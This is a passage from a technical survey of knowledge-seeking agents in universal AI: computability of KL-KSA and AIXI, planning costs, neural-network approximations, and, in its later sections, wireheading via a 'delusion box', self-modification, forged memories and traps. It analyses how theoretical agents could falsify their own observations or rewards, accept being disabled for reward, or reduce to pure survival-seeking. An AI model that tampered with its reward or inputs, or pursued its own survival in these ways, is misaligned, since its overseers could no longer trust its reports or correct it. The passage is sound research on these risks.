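|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 50 steps | Step 50 |
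| Always the next ten steps | Never |
| Discount of 0.99 per step | Step 10 or 11, which are equally good |
| Everything equally, without end | No policy is best |

An agent that always looks ten steps ahead plans to press at the tenth step. One step later, the tenth step has moved forward by one, so the agent postpones the press again. Leike and Hutter's definition allows the agent's lifetime to depend on the current step, so it does not exclude such agents.

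Wyeth and Hutter trace the failure in the last row to a discontinuous utility. A utility is continuous if histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same value. An agent that waits a million steps and then presses gets almost 1, and an agent that never presses gets 0, although their histories are the same until the press. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy always exists if the utility is continuous. A utility that depends only on the first m steps is always continuous, so a fixed lifetime guarantees a best policy for Shannon-KSA and, by the same reasoning, for KL-KSA.

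A history may also end before the horizon, so the objective must specify what such a history is worth. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. The risky action gives 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). If the rewards are bits of information and the agent keeps what it gained before the history ended, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the agent normalises its forecasts, it ignores the chance that the history ends, and always choosing the risky action is worth 2.

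Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst continuation. For an agent that counts bits, the worst continuation is one from which it learns nothing, so the risky action is again worth 2/3. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability in a universal mixture tends to match a real chance of death.

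## What can be computed or approximated

A designer who has chosen a reference machine, a set of hypotheses and a horizon has defined KL-KSA completely but still cannot run it, because the value of a plan depends on the universal prior, which no program can calculate exactly. Picking the best plan can be harder than valuing each one. The number of possible futures also grows exponentially with the horizon, so planning would take too much computation even with a prior that a computer could handle.

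### Levels of incomputability

Leike and Hutter place the prior and the agents on the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are beyond what ordinary programs can solve. They place a function f by how hard it is to decide whether f(x) exceeds a given fraction q.

| Level | Symbol | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Δ⁰₁ | Output the right answer and stop |
| Approachable from below | Σ⁰₁ | Confirm a "yes" eventually, but run for ever if the answer is "no" |
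| Limit-computable | Δ⁰₂ | Keep revising an answer that is right from some point on, without signalling when |
| One level beyond | Δ⁰₃ | The same as limit-computable, but only with a halting oracle |

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. Without one, a person can run the program and wait, which will eventually show that it stops if it does, but can never show that it will run forever. It is harder to determine whether a program will keep printing symbols forever. A program may print again after a million silent steps, or never print again after its latest symbol, so no method of revising the answer is sure to settle on the right one for every program.

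One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The forecast that the next bit after x is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both numbers rise over time. If the estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, the forecast is 0.5. If the second then rises to 0.05, the forecast drops to 0.4, and it may rise again later. The forecast therefore converges, but not steadily from below or from above.

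| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Forecast of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| M | Approachable from below | Limit-computable |
| M, normalised | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Only programs that print for ever | Beyond limit-computable | Beyond limit-computable |
| Only programs that print for ever, normalised | Beyond limit-computable | Beyond limit-computable |

The direct way to stop Shannon-KSA from counting uncertainty about whether the world will end as knowledge would be to keep only the programs that print forever, but that requires knowing which programs those are. Solomonoff's normalisation also makes the agent's probabilities add up to one, and the normalised prior is still limit-computable. For the last two rows, Leike and Hutter prove that the prior is not limit-computable, but only for a reference machine built for the purpose.

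M is not computable. If a program could calculate it, a second program could use it to write a sequence with a 0 wherever M gives 1 a probability above one half and a 1 everywhere else. M would then give each symbol of this sequence a probability of at most one half, and the first t symbols together a probability of at most 2^(−t). But if the second program is, say, 200 bits long, then by dominance M gives the first t symbols a probability of at least 2^(−200), however large t is. The two bounds contradict each other once t reaches 201.

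The journal version of Leike and Hutter's paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), includes a similar proof by Tom Sterkenburg that no program can approach M's forecasts from below. If a program could, an adversary could extend a string until the program confirmed that M assigned 0 a probability of at least one half, write a 1, and repeat. M would then assign the true next symbol a probability of at most one half infinitely often. That contradicts the convergence theorem, because the adversary's sequence is computable.

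### Near-optimal and optimal knowledge-seekers

Leike and Hutter prove that, for agents with a finite lifetime, the best achievable value is limit-computable under both Shannon-KSA's measure and KL-KSA's. Their proof uses the fact that sums, products and logarithms of limit-computable numbers are limit-computable. This fact alone does not cover KL-KSA's value, which also contains a sum over infinitely many worlds. That sum is still limit-computable because x · log₂(1/x) is at most about 0.53, so each world's noise term is at most about half its weight, and the weights have a finite total.

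Choosing an action is harder because of ties. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.75 bits. Their estimates might be 0.749 and 0.751, then 0.7502 and 0.7499, and which one is higher can keep changing forever. An exactly optimal policy can take either action, but a computation of that policy can be sure of settling on one only by establishing that they are equal, which no finite calculation can confirm. A near-optimal policy may fall short of the optimal value by up to some ε, so small differences can be ignored and the choice eventually settles.

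Leike and Hutter prove the main theorem about computing knowledge-seeking agents. For every ε > 0, some limit-computable policy always has a value within ε of the best, and some exactly optimal policy is in Δ⁰₃, one level higher. AIXI has the same upper bounds, so over a finite lifetime the theorem places knowledge-seeking no higher than reward-seeking. Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of reference machine. For knowledge-seeking agents they prove only upper bounds, so exactly optimal policies may exist at a lower level than Δ⁰₃.

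With an infinite, discounted horizon, near-optimal AIXI is limit-computable (Δ⁰₂), but the journal version places near-optimal knowledge-seekers only at Δ⁰₃ and exactly optimal ones at Δ⁰₄. The proof for AIXI relies on rewards never being negative, which means its estimated total can only grow as a program looks further ahead. It doesn't carry over to knowledge-seekers because entropy terms can shrink as the program does so. The extra level seems avoidable if a computable discount multiplies each step's own score. With 32 possible percepts, each step is worth at most 5 bits on average. With a discount of 0.99, the steps after the 459th carry 1 per cent of the total weight, so a program that ignored them would be wrong by at most 0.05 bits.

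How an agent treats histories that end also affects how hard it is to compute. Hutter's original formula for AIXI counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter show that, for some reference machines, even a near-optimal version of that agent is not limit-computable.

### A limit-computable BayesExp

BayesExp follows an information-seeking policy whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold εₜ, and AIXI's reward-seeking policy otherwise. In the original agent, both policies are exactly optimal. Leike and Hutter replace them with near-optimal ones. At step t, the reward-seeking policy may fall short of the optimum by 2^(−t) and the information-seeking policy by εₜ/2. The resulting agent is limit-computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, under the same conditions on the horizon and thresholds as the original.

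The proof changes little because the permitted losses shrink to zero. Each exploration phase now has an expected gain of at least εₜ/2 instead of εₜ, which doubles the upper bound on the number of phases. In the earlier example with a 10-bit prior, the upper bound on the share of time spent exploring after 100 million steps rises from 0.46 to 0.92 per cent. This bound still goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

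The 2015 paper leaves three questions open. Leike and Hutter expected that exactly optimal knowledge-seekers cannot be placed below Δ⁰₃, that the original BayesExp is not limit-computable, and that the results on programs that print for ever hold for every reference machine. The journal version settles none of these questions, though it proves that BayesExp is in Δ⁰₃.

### Why a limit-computable policy is not a usable program

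The calculation behind a limit-computable policy eventually settles on the right action, but nothing indicates when it has. Suppose a 20-bit program searches through 10¹⁰⁰ cases before it prints its first symbol. Its weight is about one in a million, but an approximation that runs programs step by step leaves it out until the search ends. No computable formula gives, for each program length, a time by which every program of that length that will ever print has started printing.

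An agent in the world cannot wait, and if it acts on whatever answer it has after a fixed amount of calculation, it follows a computable policy, to which the theorem about BayesExp does not apply. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is incomputable shows how such a policy can fail. They describe a world that gives no reward as long as the agent follows a particular policy, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. If the policy is computable, so is the world. Therefore, for every computable deterministic policy, there is a computable world in which the policy never receives any reward, although deviating from it once would earn a reward of 1 at every later step.

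Random choices help only in part, because a computable world can reward whichever action the policy is less likely to take. The same construction works against agents that seek knowledge. If the world shows unknown digits only after an action that departs from the policy, an agent that follows the policy never sees them. The limit-computable version of BayesExp avoids this problem because no computable world can compute the agent's final choice in time.

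Another line of research changes the set of hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains that adding a deterministic oracle still leaves the best predictor outside the enlarged class, because its forecasts are only limit-computable relative to that oracle. Researchers therefore use a reflective oracle, which supplies information about the outputs of machines with access to the same oracle (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). The best predictor can then belong to the class it predicts.

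*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that some reflective oracles are limit-computable for any finite set of output symbols. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a version of AIXI built on such an oracle has an anytime algorithm that uses random choices, which is a better result than anyone has shown for exactly optimal AIXI. An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any time, but it gives no measure of how good its current answer is.

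### The cost of planning

Even if the agent were given the probabilities, it would still have to search a tree of possible futures. With A actions and N percepts, a tree of m steps has (A · N)^m branches.

| Actions and percepts | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions, 2 percepts | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 actions, 32 percepts | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹¹⁰ |
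| 10 actions, 256 percepts | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁶⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

The middle row corresponds to Aslanides's maze, where each percept consists of four binary wall readings and a reward that is either given or withheld, for 32 possible percepts. A computer that checked a billion branches per second would need about 350,000 years to plan ten steps in this maze. With a discount of 0.99, the effective horizon is 459 steps, which gives about 10²⁷⁶ branches even with two actions and two percepts.

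When a world has few states and the agent can see which one it is in, many branches of the planning tree lead to the same situation, and a program can merge them. A learning agent can seldom do this, because two histories that end in the same state may leave it with different beliefs. Planning can be hard even when actions only gather information and never change the hidden state. The journal version cites a result that, in such worlds, deciding whether some plan exceeds a given value is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

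An agent can reduce the search by learning from its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes Self-AIXI, a reward-seeking agent that predicts its own later actions and searches only for a better next action. Its behaviour converges to AIXI's, but only if its hypotheses about its own policy include the true one.

### Small sets of worlds and sampled futures

Aslanides makes his agents practical by giving them far fewer hypotheses. In one version, each hypothesis places the reward dispenser on a different tile, so a 10 × 10 maze needs at most 100 weights, and the computer updates them exactly. The other version keeps separate beliefs about each tile. If every tile could be a wall, an empty space or a dispenser, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible mazes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, but the program needs only 100 small tables because it treats the tiles as independent. It therefore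 cannot learn any pattern connecting them. Finding a dispenser on one tile doesn't affect the agent's beliefs about the others, even if the maze has only one dispenser.

For planning, Aslanides uses ρUCT, a search method that samples possible futures instead of listing them all. It draws percepts from the agent's current beliefs and favors actions that scored well in earlier samples or have few samples so far. The experiments with Inq used 600 samples to plan six steps ahead, in a tree of about 1.7 × 10¹³ branches.

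In one test, Aslanides gave an agent the true maze, so it had nothing to learn, and varied the number of samples. With very few samples, the agent never found the dispenser. An agent with perfect beliefs can therefore fail because its search is poor. Poor search can also make a knowledge-seeker look incurious, since an informative observation that no sample reaches adds nothing to the score of the plan that leads to it.

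### Information gain with neural networks

Larger problems need a model that can learn from images or sensor readings, usually a neural network. VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration; Houthooft et al., 2016) rewards an agent for changes in its beliefs about the weights of a network that predicts the next state of the world. The agent represents these beliefs as a probability distribution over the weights. The exact distribution after each observation is too complicated to calculate, so a variational method approximates it with the closest distribution from a simpler family. For a network with a million weights, a normal distribution that includes every correlation would need about 5 × 10¹¹ numbers, while one that treats the weights as independent needs two million. The agent's bonus is the divergence from the old distribution to the new one.

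Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that VIME computes this bonus only after the agent has seen the result, and for one step at a time. The agent can learn to return to places where it learned something, but it doesn't use the bonus to plan a route to a place it has never seen. Caron and colleagues instead estimate expected information gain in advance, as the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. KL-KSA satisfies the same formula.

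Researchers obtain several forecasts by training several networks on the agent's experience and treating each as a hypothesis. If one network gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the estimated information gain is 0.531 bits, the same as KL-KSA's expected gain from the first toss of the biased coin. If both networks give heads a probability of 0.5, the estimated gain is zero, no matter how unpredictable the coin is.

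Caron and colleagues' agent, PTS-BE, uses the networks to imagine future trajectories, adds the estimated gain at every imagined step to the predicted reward, and trains its policy on the results. One test was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added random noise to the car's movement, either constant or stronger at high speed and near the bottom. The agent imagined 10 trajectories of 100 steps each and had 1,000 real steps to solve the task.

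| Exploration bonus | Solved, constant noise | Solved, varying noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 runs | 18 of 20 runs |
| Entropy of the forecast | 10 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 runs |

The planner and networks are the same, so the comparison isolates the difference between KL-KSA's objective and Shannon-KSA's. Planning also mattered, since with constant noise, agents that received either bonus only after acting, without planning for it, did no better than random actions. In a separate set of mazes, planning without a bonus brought little improvement, so the gains there came from combining the two.

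Caron and colleagues also compared ensembles of networks with Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose probabilities a computer can update exactly. In a chain of 50 states with the large reward at the far end, both did better than VIME, and the Gaussian process did only slightly better than the ensemble. The exact method takes much more computation because its training time grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. The researchers used a faster approximation that summarises the data with a smaller set of points.

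### When an approximate bonus rewards noise

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) reports a less favourable result. It tested two agents in grid worlds with walls, lava and slippery ice. One kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. The other, based on the Dreamer system, learned its own model of the world from images. Over 10,000 steps, the table-based agent discovered the most states when it sought information, but it also spent time trying to predict where it would slide on the ice. Its update rule gives experience so much weight that, after one visit to an ordinary tile, the agent predicts the result of that move with about 99 per cent probability. Ice takes far more visits to learn, so it stays attractive to the agent for longer.

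The Dreamer agent had a more serious problem in a harmless world whose walls moved at random, where it kept watching the walls and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that in practice, contrary to what theory suggests, information gain often fails to distinguish noise from something the agent could learn.

Their formula suggests a narrower conclusion, because the Dreamer agent's bonus measures information about a passing state and not about how the world works. The bonus is the divergence between the agent's descriptions of the current state before and after it sees the new image. A wall that moves at random provides this kind of information for ever, like the die in the previous section, whereas KL-KSA would gain nothing more from watching the wall once it had learned how the wall moves. The ensemble in Caron and colleagues' experiments also stopped favouring noise,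 because its members came to assign similar probabilities to each result. The two studies reward information about different things, so the Dreamer agent's failure does not count against KL-KSA's objective. It does show that a convenient approximation can easily replace that objective with Shannon-KSA's.

### Which guarantees carry over

The table compares the limit-computable policies with the two kinds of approximation that can run.

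| Property of ideal KL-KSA | Near-optimal policy, in the limit | Small set of worlds, exact updating | Ensemble of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers every computable world | Yes | No | No |
| Scores known noise at zero | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the networks agree on the probabilities |
| Can expect only finite information in total | With a finite-entropy prior or a finite lifetime | Yes | Not proved |
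| Learns to predict actions it does not take | Only if ε shrinks to zero and the horizon has no end | Only if the true world is in the set and the search is good enough | Not proved |

A near-optimal policy with a fixed ε may ignore every experiment worth less than ε. Its forecasts for untried policies may then keep some error forever, by the inequality in the section on KL-KSA. Leike and Hutter allow ε to shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, which would remove this error. But the earlier learning proof needs an infinite, undiscounted horizon, while their computability theorem for knowledge-seekers covers finite lifetimes, so the two results do not apply to the same agent.

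An agent that starts with 100 equally likely positions for the dispenser can expect to gain at most 6.6 bits of information in total. If the maze actually has two dispensers and none of the agent's hypotheses allow for that, none of the guarantees apply, and the agent may rule out every hypothesis.

For neural networks, Caron and colleagues prove that the bonus shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that the starting beliefs give some weight to the neighbourhood of the truth and that the data are enough to identify the truth. They also calculate the rate for one type of Gaussian process. Ignoring constants, the bonus shrinks tenfold when the data grow a thousandfold, for a moderately smooth rule (smoothness 2) with two input dimensions. With ten dimensions, the same reduction requires ten million times as much data.

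This theorem assumes that the agent's own choices eventually provide the evidence it needs, whereas the theorem about KL-KSA proves it. Caron and colleagues' proof also concerns exact Bayesian beliefs, which an ensemble only approximates. Five networks trained on the same experience may all predict that an unopened door leads to an empty room. Because they agree, the estimated gain from opening the door is zero, and the agent has no reason to look. KL-KSA with the universal prior never reaches that state, because it always gives some weight to every computable world in which the room is not empty.

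## Whether an agent can fake knowledge

An agent could deliberately raise its score by interfering with whatever produces it. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains' reward circuits. Orseau told Muehlhauser that nobody can fake knowledge this way, because an agent that plants something for itself to find already knows what it planted. He was "not 100% sure", but thought knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial objective with this property.

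### The delusion box

The claim goes back to a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau. They split the world into an inner environment, which works as usual, and a "delusion box" between that environment and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program d to the box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives d(oᵉ), which at first equals oᵉ. The inner environment has no access to the program, so a delusion has no side effects there. The agent isn't told about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to give the box's existence a probability P as high as their arguments need.

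The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth at least P per step. If the agent expects an average reward of r without using the box, leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), where the second term allows for a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 0.67 for r = 0.5 and 0.91 for r = 0.9. It needs to falsify only the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world.

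The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps but three false observations can imitate success, using the box is worth P/8 and working honestly is worth 1/1,024. The agent therefore cheats if P exceeds 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show a predictable sequence in place of everything the agent would otherwise see. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent would make more errors learning the whole inner environment than learning that there is a box. But this advantage may be small. In a deterministic world, a Solomonoff predictor makes only a limited number of errors, after which the box offers no further advantage. The errors continue, and keep the box attractive, only in a world that involves chance.

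The knowledge-seeking agent here is Square-KSA. When the box shows a sequence the agent chose, every world with such a box produces the same percepts, so the agent can't rule any of them out. It has to look at the inner environment to reduce their combined weight.

Knowledge is easy to fake if it is defined, as it naturally might be, as the ability to predict one's own future under every policy. By that definition, an agent would know everything as soon as it locked itself in the trap with constant observations, which would suit the prediction-seeker just as well as the box. KL-KSA also gains this ability in the long run, by the theorem about actions not taken, but its score measures what it has learned about the world from its percepts. If four bits about the world are unknown when the agent enters the trap, they stay unknown and add nothing to its score.

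### How far the argument holds

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and "arguments" and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous results. They claim only that a knowledge-seeking planner that already knows the real environment "will not consistently use" the box, which permits occasional use. They expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Orseau's optimality theorem partly supports this, since the learner's value approaches the planner's for certain horizons, but policies with nearly equal values can still take different actions.

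A stronger result holds for KL-KSA if the agent already knows how the box works. Instead of following a plan that uses the box, the agent can leave the observation alone, calculate what the box would have shown, and act as the original plan requires. After every step it has at least as much evidence as it would have had with the box, so the best plan without the box is at least as informative as any plan with it. Processing an observation cannot add information about its source, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. If the agent doesn't yet know how the box works, experimenting with it does yield information, but that information is genuine knowledge about the box.

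The table uses the same four worlds A, B, C and D, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the same test that identifies the real one. The agent can pass the result through the box before looking at it.

| What the box does | Shannon score (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Chance of predicting the percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the result as it is | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Swaps the labels A and B | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
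| Shows only whether the world is A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always shows A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows one of four pictures at random | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Swapping labels does no harm because the agent can swap them back. The last row covers the detuned television, which deludes Orseau's 2011 agent but not KL-KSA. Ring and Orseau's argument does not cover this case because their worlds are deterministic and their box runs a fixed function.

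A program that generates pseudorandom digits wouldn't fool an ideal agent, which could calculate the digits in advance. But an agent with limited computing power can be surprised by the output of a program it wrote itself, much as the encrypted stream surprises Schmidhuber's agent. Orseau's premise that the agent already knows what it planted therefore requires unlimited computing power and a perfect memory.

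The same premise also protects other objectives, which weakens Orseau's suggestion that knowledge-seeking may be unique. Suppose an agent wants there to be many trees and uses its model of the world to judge how many there are. If it programs the box to show a forest, it knows that the picture is no evidence of trees, so it gains nothing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends objectives of this kind as the natural way to avoid wireheading. They work only if the agent's model is accurate, but the same paper points out that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Knowledge-seeking still has the advantage that nobody needs to specify which part of the model represents trees.

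### When the world can change the agent

The delusion box can alter what the agent sees but not how it thinks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, an agent with clear input and output channels for whom AIXI is a good model, with Emmy, who is part of the world she reasons about. Even an agent like Alexei can foresee that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors, as Orseau explained to Muehlhauser, but it can't foresee that heat or a drug would change its reasoning. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, considers a range of agents partly embedded in the world, and identifies opportunities for wireheading that this embedding creates.

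In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent rewrite its own code, which the environment can read but not change. They introduce the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of extremely high reward to an agent if it makes itself unable to do anything but a default action. A reward-maximiser accepts if it believes the offer.

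A knowledge-seeker might also agree to be disabled in exchange for percepts, because Square-KSA's utility, −ξ(h), depends only on the history. Suppose the agent would see a million unknown digits if it were disabled, but could discover only a thousand by acting for itself. Accepting would then have the higher utility. The digits would formally eliminate many worlds, but no working agent would be left to draw the conclusions. This is closer to fake knowledge than anything the delusion box can produce.

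In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They simplify by allowing only one alternative program, a "simpleton" that always does the same thing. A reward-seeker with a delusion box then gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is that of an agent whose only goal is survival. The prediction-seeker also needs to survive, but its box hides the inner environment and any threats in it. It has to choose between making prediction errors and staying ignorant of danger.

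Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeker doesn't reduce to a survival agent, because staying intact is necessary for learning but isn't rewarded by itself. Their argument is about a related agent that scores 1 whenever a percept surprises it, and they assume that a modified agent receives only predictable percepts. That assumption excludes the reward in digits described above.

### Forged memories

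In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring keep the code fixed but let a deterministic world rewrite the agent's record of its past. The agent's one defence is to recalculate what it would have done at each point in the record. If any recorded action differs, the record is false.

A world can get around this check by making the agent forget. It lets the agent act for ten steps, deletes the last five from the record, changes the latest observation that remains, and repeats. The record stays consistent with the agent's policy because the world has deleted every action that followed the changed observation. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers 500 of them and has missed 100 forgeries.

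An agent with a reliable clock would notice the missing steps, so Orseau and Ring next require the record to have the right length. They argue that a world can still deceive prediction-seekers and reward-seekers without limit. In some worlds these agents eventually become predictable to a program, and the world can then produce false histories containing exactly the actions the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring argue that the knowledge-seeker can be deceived this way only finitely many times, because no program can predict its actions.

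The theorem about KL-KSA supports the premise. Suppose a program could predict all of KL-KSA's actions from some step on. Then there would be a computable world that matched the real one until the agent deviated from the prediction, after which the agent's observations would differ. Because the agent would never deviate, the two worlds would keep their relative weights. A deviation would therefore always offer at least some fixed positive amount of information. But under the four conditions given earlier, the information value of every policy goes to zero, so no such program can exist.

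The conclusion is less secure. A forger doesn't need to predict every action. It can succeed without limit if, say, every tenth action is predictable, a point Orseau and Ring make about reward-seekers that explore. They also admit that they haven't ruled out a way to turn a genuine history into a false but consistent one. KL-KSA's theorem and Orseau's earlier one both assume unaltered memory, so neither applies directly to an agent whose memory is under attack.

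Memory erasure also puts deterministic agents at a disadvantage. Orseau and Ring prove this with a world that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same content and rewards only actions that differ from the one taken at step 2. A deterministic agent repeats that action forever and earns nothing, while an agent that chooses between two actions by coin toss earns a reward half the time. If the world showed an unread digit in place of each reward, a deterministic knowledge-seeker would never see one.

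An agent that knows its memory is unreliable has to work out which worlds could have produced its present memory m, without knowing how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose the probability

ρ*(m) = Σ w(q) · (1/Γ) · Σ γₜ

where the outer sum runs over worlds q, the inner one over the steps t at which q writes m, and Γ is the sum of all the discounts. A world that always writes m gives it probability 1. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a world that runs through all possible memories and reaches m only at step 1,000 gives it about 4 in 10 million. For an agent that acts, the calculation threatens to go round in circles, because the agent's past choices depended on earlier memories that it no longer has. Orseau and Ring avoid this by averaging over all possible action sequences, but suspect that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign these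 probabilities.

### Forgetting and relearning

An agent that can lose knowledge may be able to score twice by learning the same thing again. Whether this works depends on a detail of the definitions that makes no difference when the agent cannot lose knowledge. In this example, the agent reads the answer to a yes-or-no question about the world ten times, and both answers are equally likely at the start. After each of the first nine readings, something resets the agent's memory to its state before the reading. The figures are in bits, except those for the square utility.

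| What the measure counts | Each reading | Each erasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at each percept | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Surprise of the history in the final memory | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Square utility of the final memory, compared with the start | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Information gain from each percept | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Divergence at every change of belief | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Fall in entropy at every change of belief | 1 | −1 | 1 |

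KL-KSA's total information is limited because terms cancel between steps, as each step starts with the beliefs the last one ended with. Erasing the agent's memory breaks this link, and measures that add up a separate score for each percept then reward the agent for every repetition. The divergence becomes infinite because the restored beliefs give weight to a world that the agent had ruled out. The divergence and entropy definitions of information gain always lead to the same behaviour when memory is intact, but they differ completely when it is erased.

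The agent in Ring and Orseau's thought experiment has no incentive to forget information in order to relearn it, since its utility depends on the whole history at a single later step. Schmidhuber's agent has this incentive unless its reward also counts losses. Rewarded only for improvements, it would collect another 950 bits if its compressor forgot the repeated block in the earlier example and found it again. AIXI has no incentive to forget anything useful. BayesExp and Inq don't seek erasure for its own sake either, but each erasure would let them learn the lost information again and could restart their exploration.

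An agent that assumes its memory is outside the world can't plan to erase it, so it may lose memories but doesn't try to. The incentive to erase memory appears once the agent's model of the world includes its own memory.

Counting the fall in entropy removes the reward for relearning but leaves another loophole. If the agent can edit its beliefs, it can write down "yes" with certainty without reading the answer, and its entropy falls by 1 bit. A better measure judges the final beliefs by the weight they give to whichever world is real, and averages over worlds with the weights the agent started with:

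score = Σ w(ν) · Eν log₂ [b(ν)/w(ν)]

Here b(ν) is the weight on world ν in the final memory. If the agent updates honestly and its memory stays intact, the score equals KL-KSA's expected total gain. One reading scores 1 bit, and so do ten readings with nine erasures. Writing down "yes" without looking scores −0.74 bits at 90 per cent confidence and minus infinity at certainty. However the final memory came about, even through forgery or forgetting, the score can't exceed the mutual information between that memory and the world.

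### What would settle the question

A definition that tampering can't inflate is only part of an answer. It remains to show that an agent inside the world would pursue such a score without corrupting itself. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, provide a setting in which one could try to prove this. Their agent is a block of memory in a world that stores it, can change it and performs all its computations. The designer chooses the first contents of the block, π₁, up to a fixed length, to maximise

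V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where πₜ is the state of the block at step t, ρ is the designer's forecast of the world, and the sum runs over possible states. They leave the utility u open, so a measure of knowledge could go there. But u would have to read beliefs out of the bits in the block, and Orseau and Ring warn that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear once they interact.

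The positive result would be a theorem that, for a broad class of worlds, the best initial program under such a score learns to predict its world accurately and does not give up that knowledge to raise its score. The class can't include every world. Orseau and Ring point out that for each reward-seeking program there is a world that always gives that program 0 and every other program 1. Similarly, a world's contents could be hidden from one particular program and visible to all the others. A counterexample would also be decisive if it described an ordinary world, not designed to thwart a particular program, in which the best program under every reasonable measure of knowledge deceives itself.

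A further theorem would have to cover agents that choose their own modifications. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that accept a change to themselves only after proving it acceptable. An agent whose reasoning about its successors is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one whose reasoning is too weak can't approve even obviously good ones. A knowledge-seeker that wants to protect its memory by rewriting its own code would face the same difficulty.

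Work on embedded versions of AIXI continues. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the assumption that agents are decoupled from their environment. The essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* aims to rigorously formulate the informal claims about AIXI's limits as an embedded agent, with the expectation that many of the problems can be repaired or never arise in practice. For knowledge-seeking agents, the repair would have to start with the choice of u, because several of the usual measures reward an agent for forgetting.

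## Irreversible actions and harm to others

A knowledge-seeking agent with an intact memory can still lose its chance to learn by entering a trap. Orseau et al. show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent that enters one loses everything it could have learned outside. A reward-seeking agent does not have this reason to avoid a trap that yields high reward.

### When the agent is unsure about the trap

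This reasoning protects the agent only from traps it already believes in. Suppose it has a single chance to pull a lever that leads into a trap with probability q and otherwise does nothing, and that the next percept reveals which. Outside the trap, the agent can learn a further R bits. Pulling the lever answers a yes-or-no question worth Ent(q) bits, but the agent keeps its access to the other R bits only with probability 1 − q. It therefore pulls the lever if

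Ent(q) > q · R

| Chance that the lever leads into a trap | Information from pulling it (bits) | The agent pulls it if R is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Never pulls it |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 8.1 bits |
| 0.000001 | 0.000021 | 21.4 bits |

As the chance of a trap falls, the lever becomes less informative, but the expected loss falls even faster. In the last row, an agent with 20 bits left to learn would risk all of them for about 0.00002 bits. Because q is the agent's belief, which depends on its prior, an agent that puts the chance of a trap at one in a million will pull the lever even if it always leads into one.

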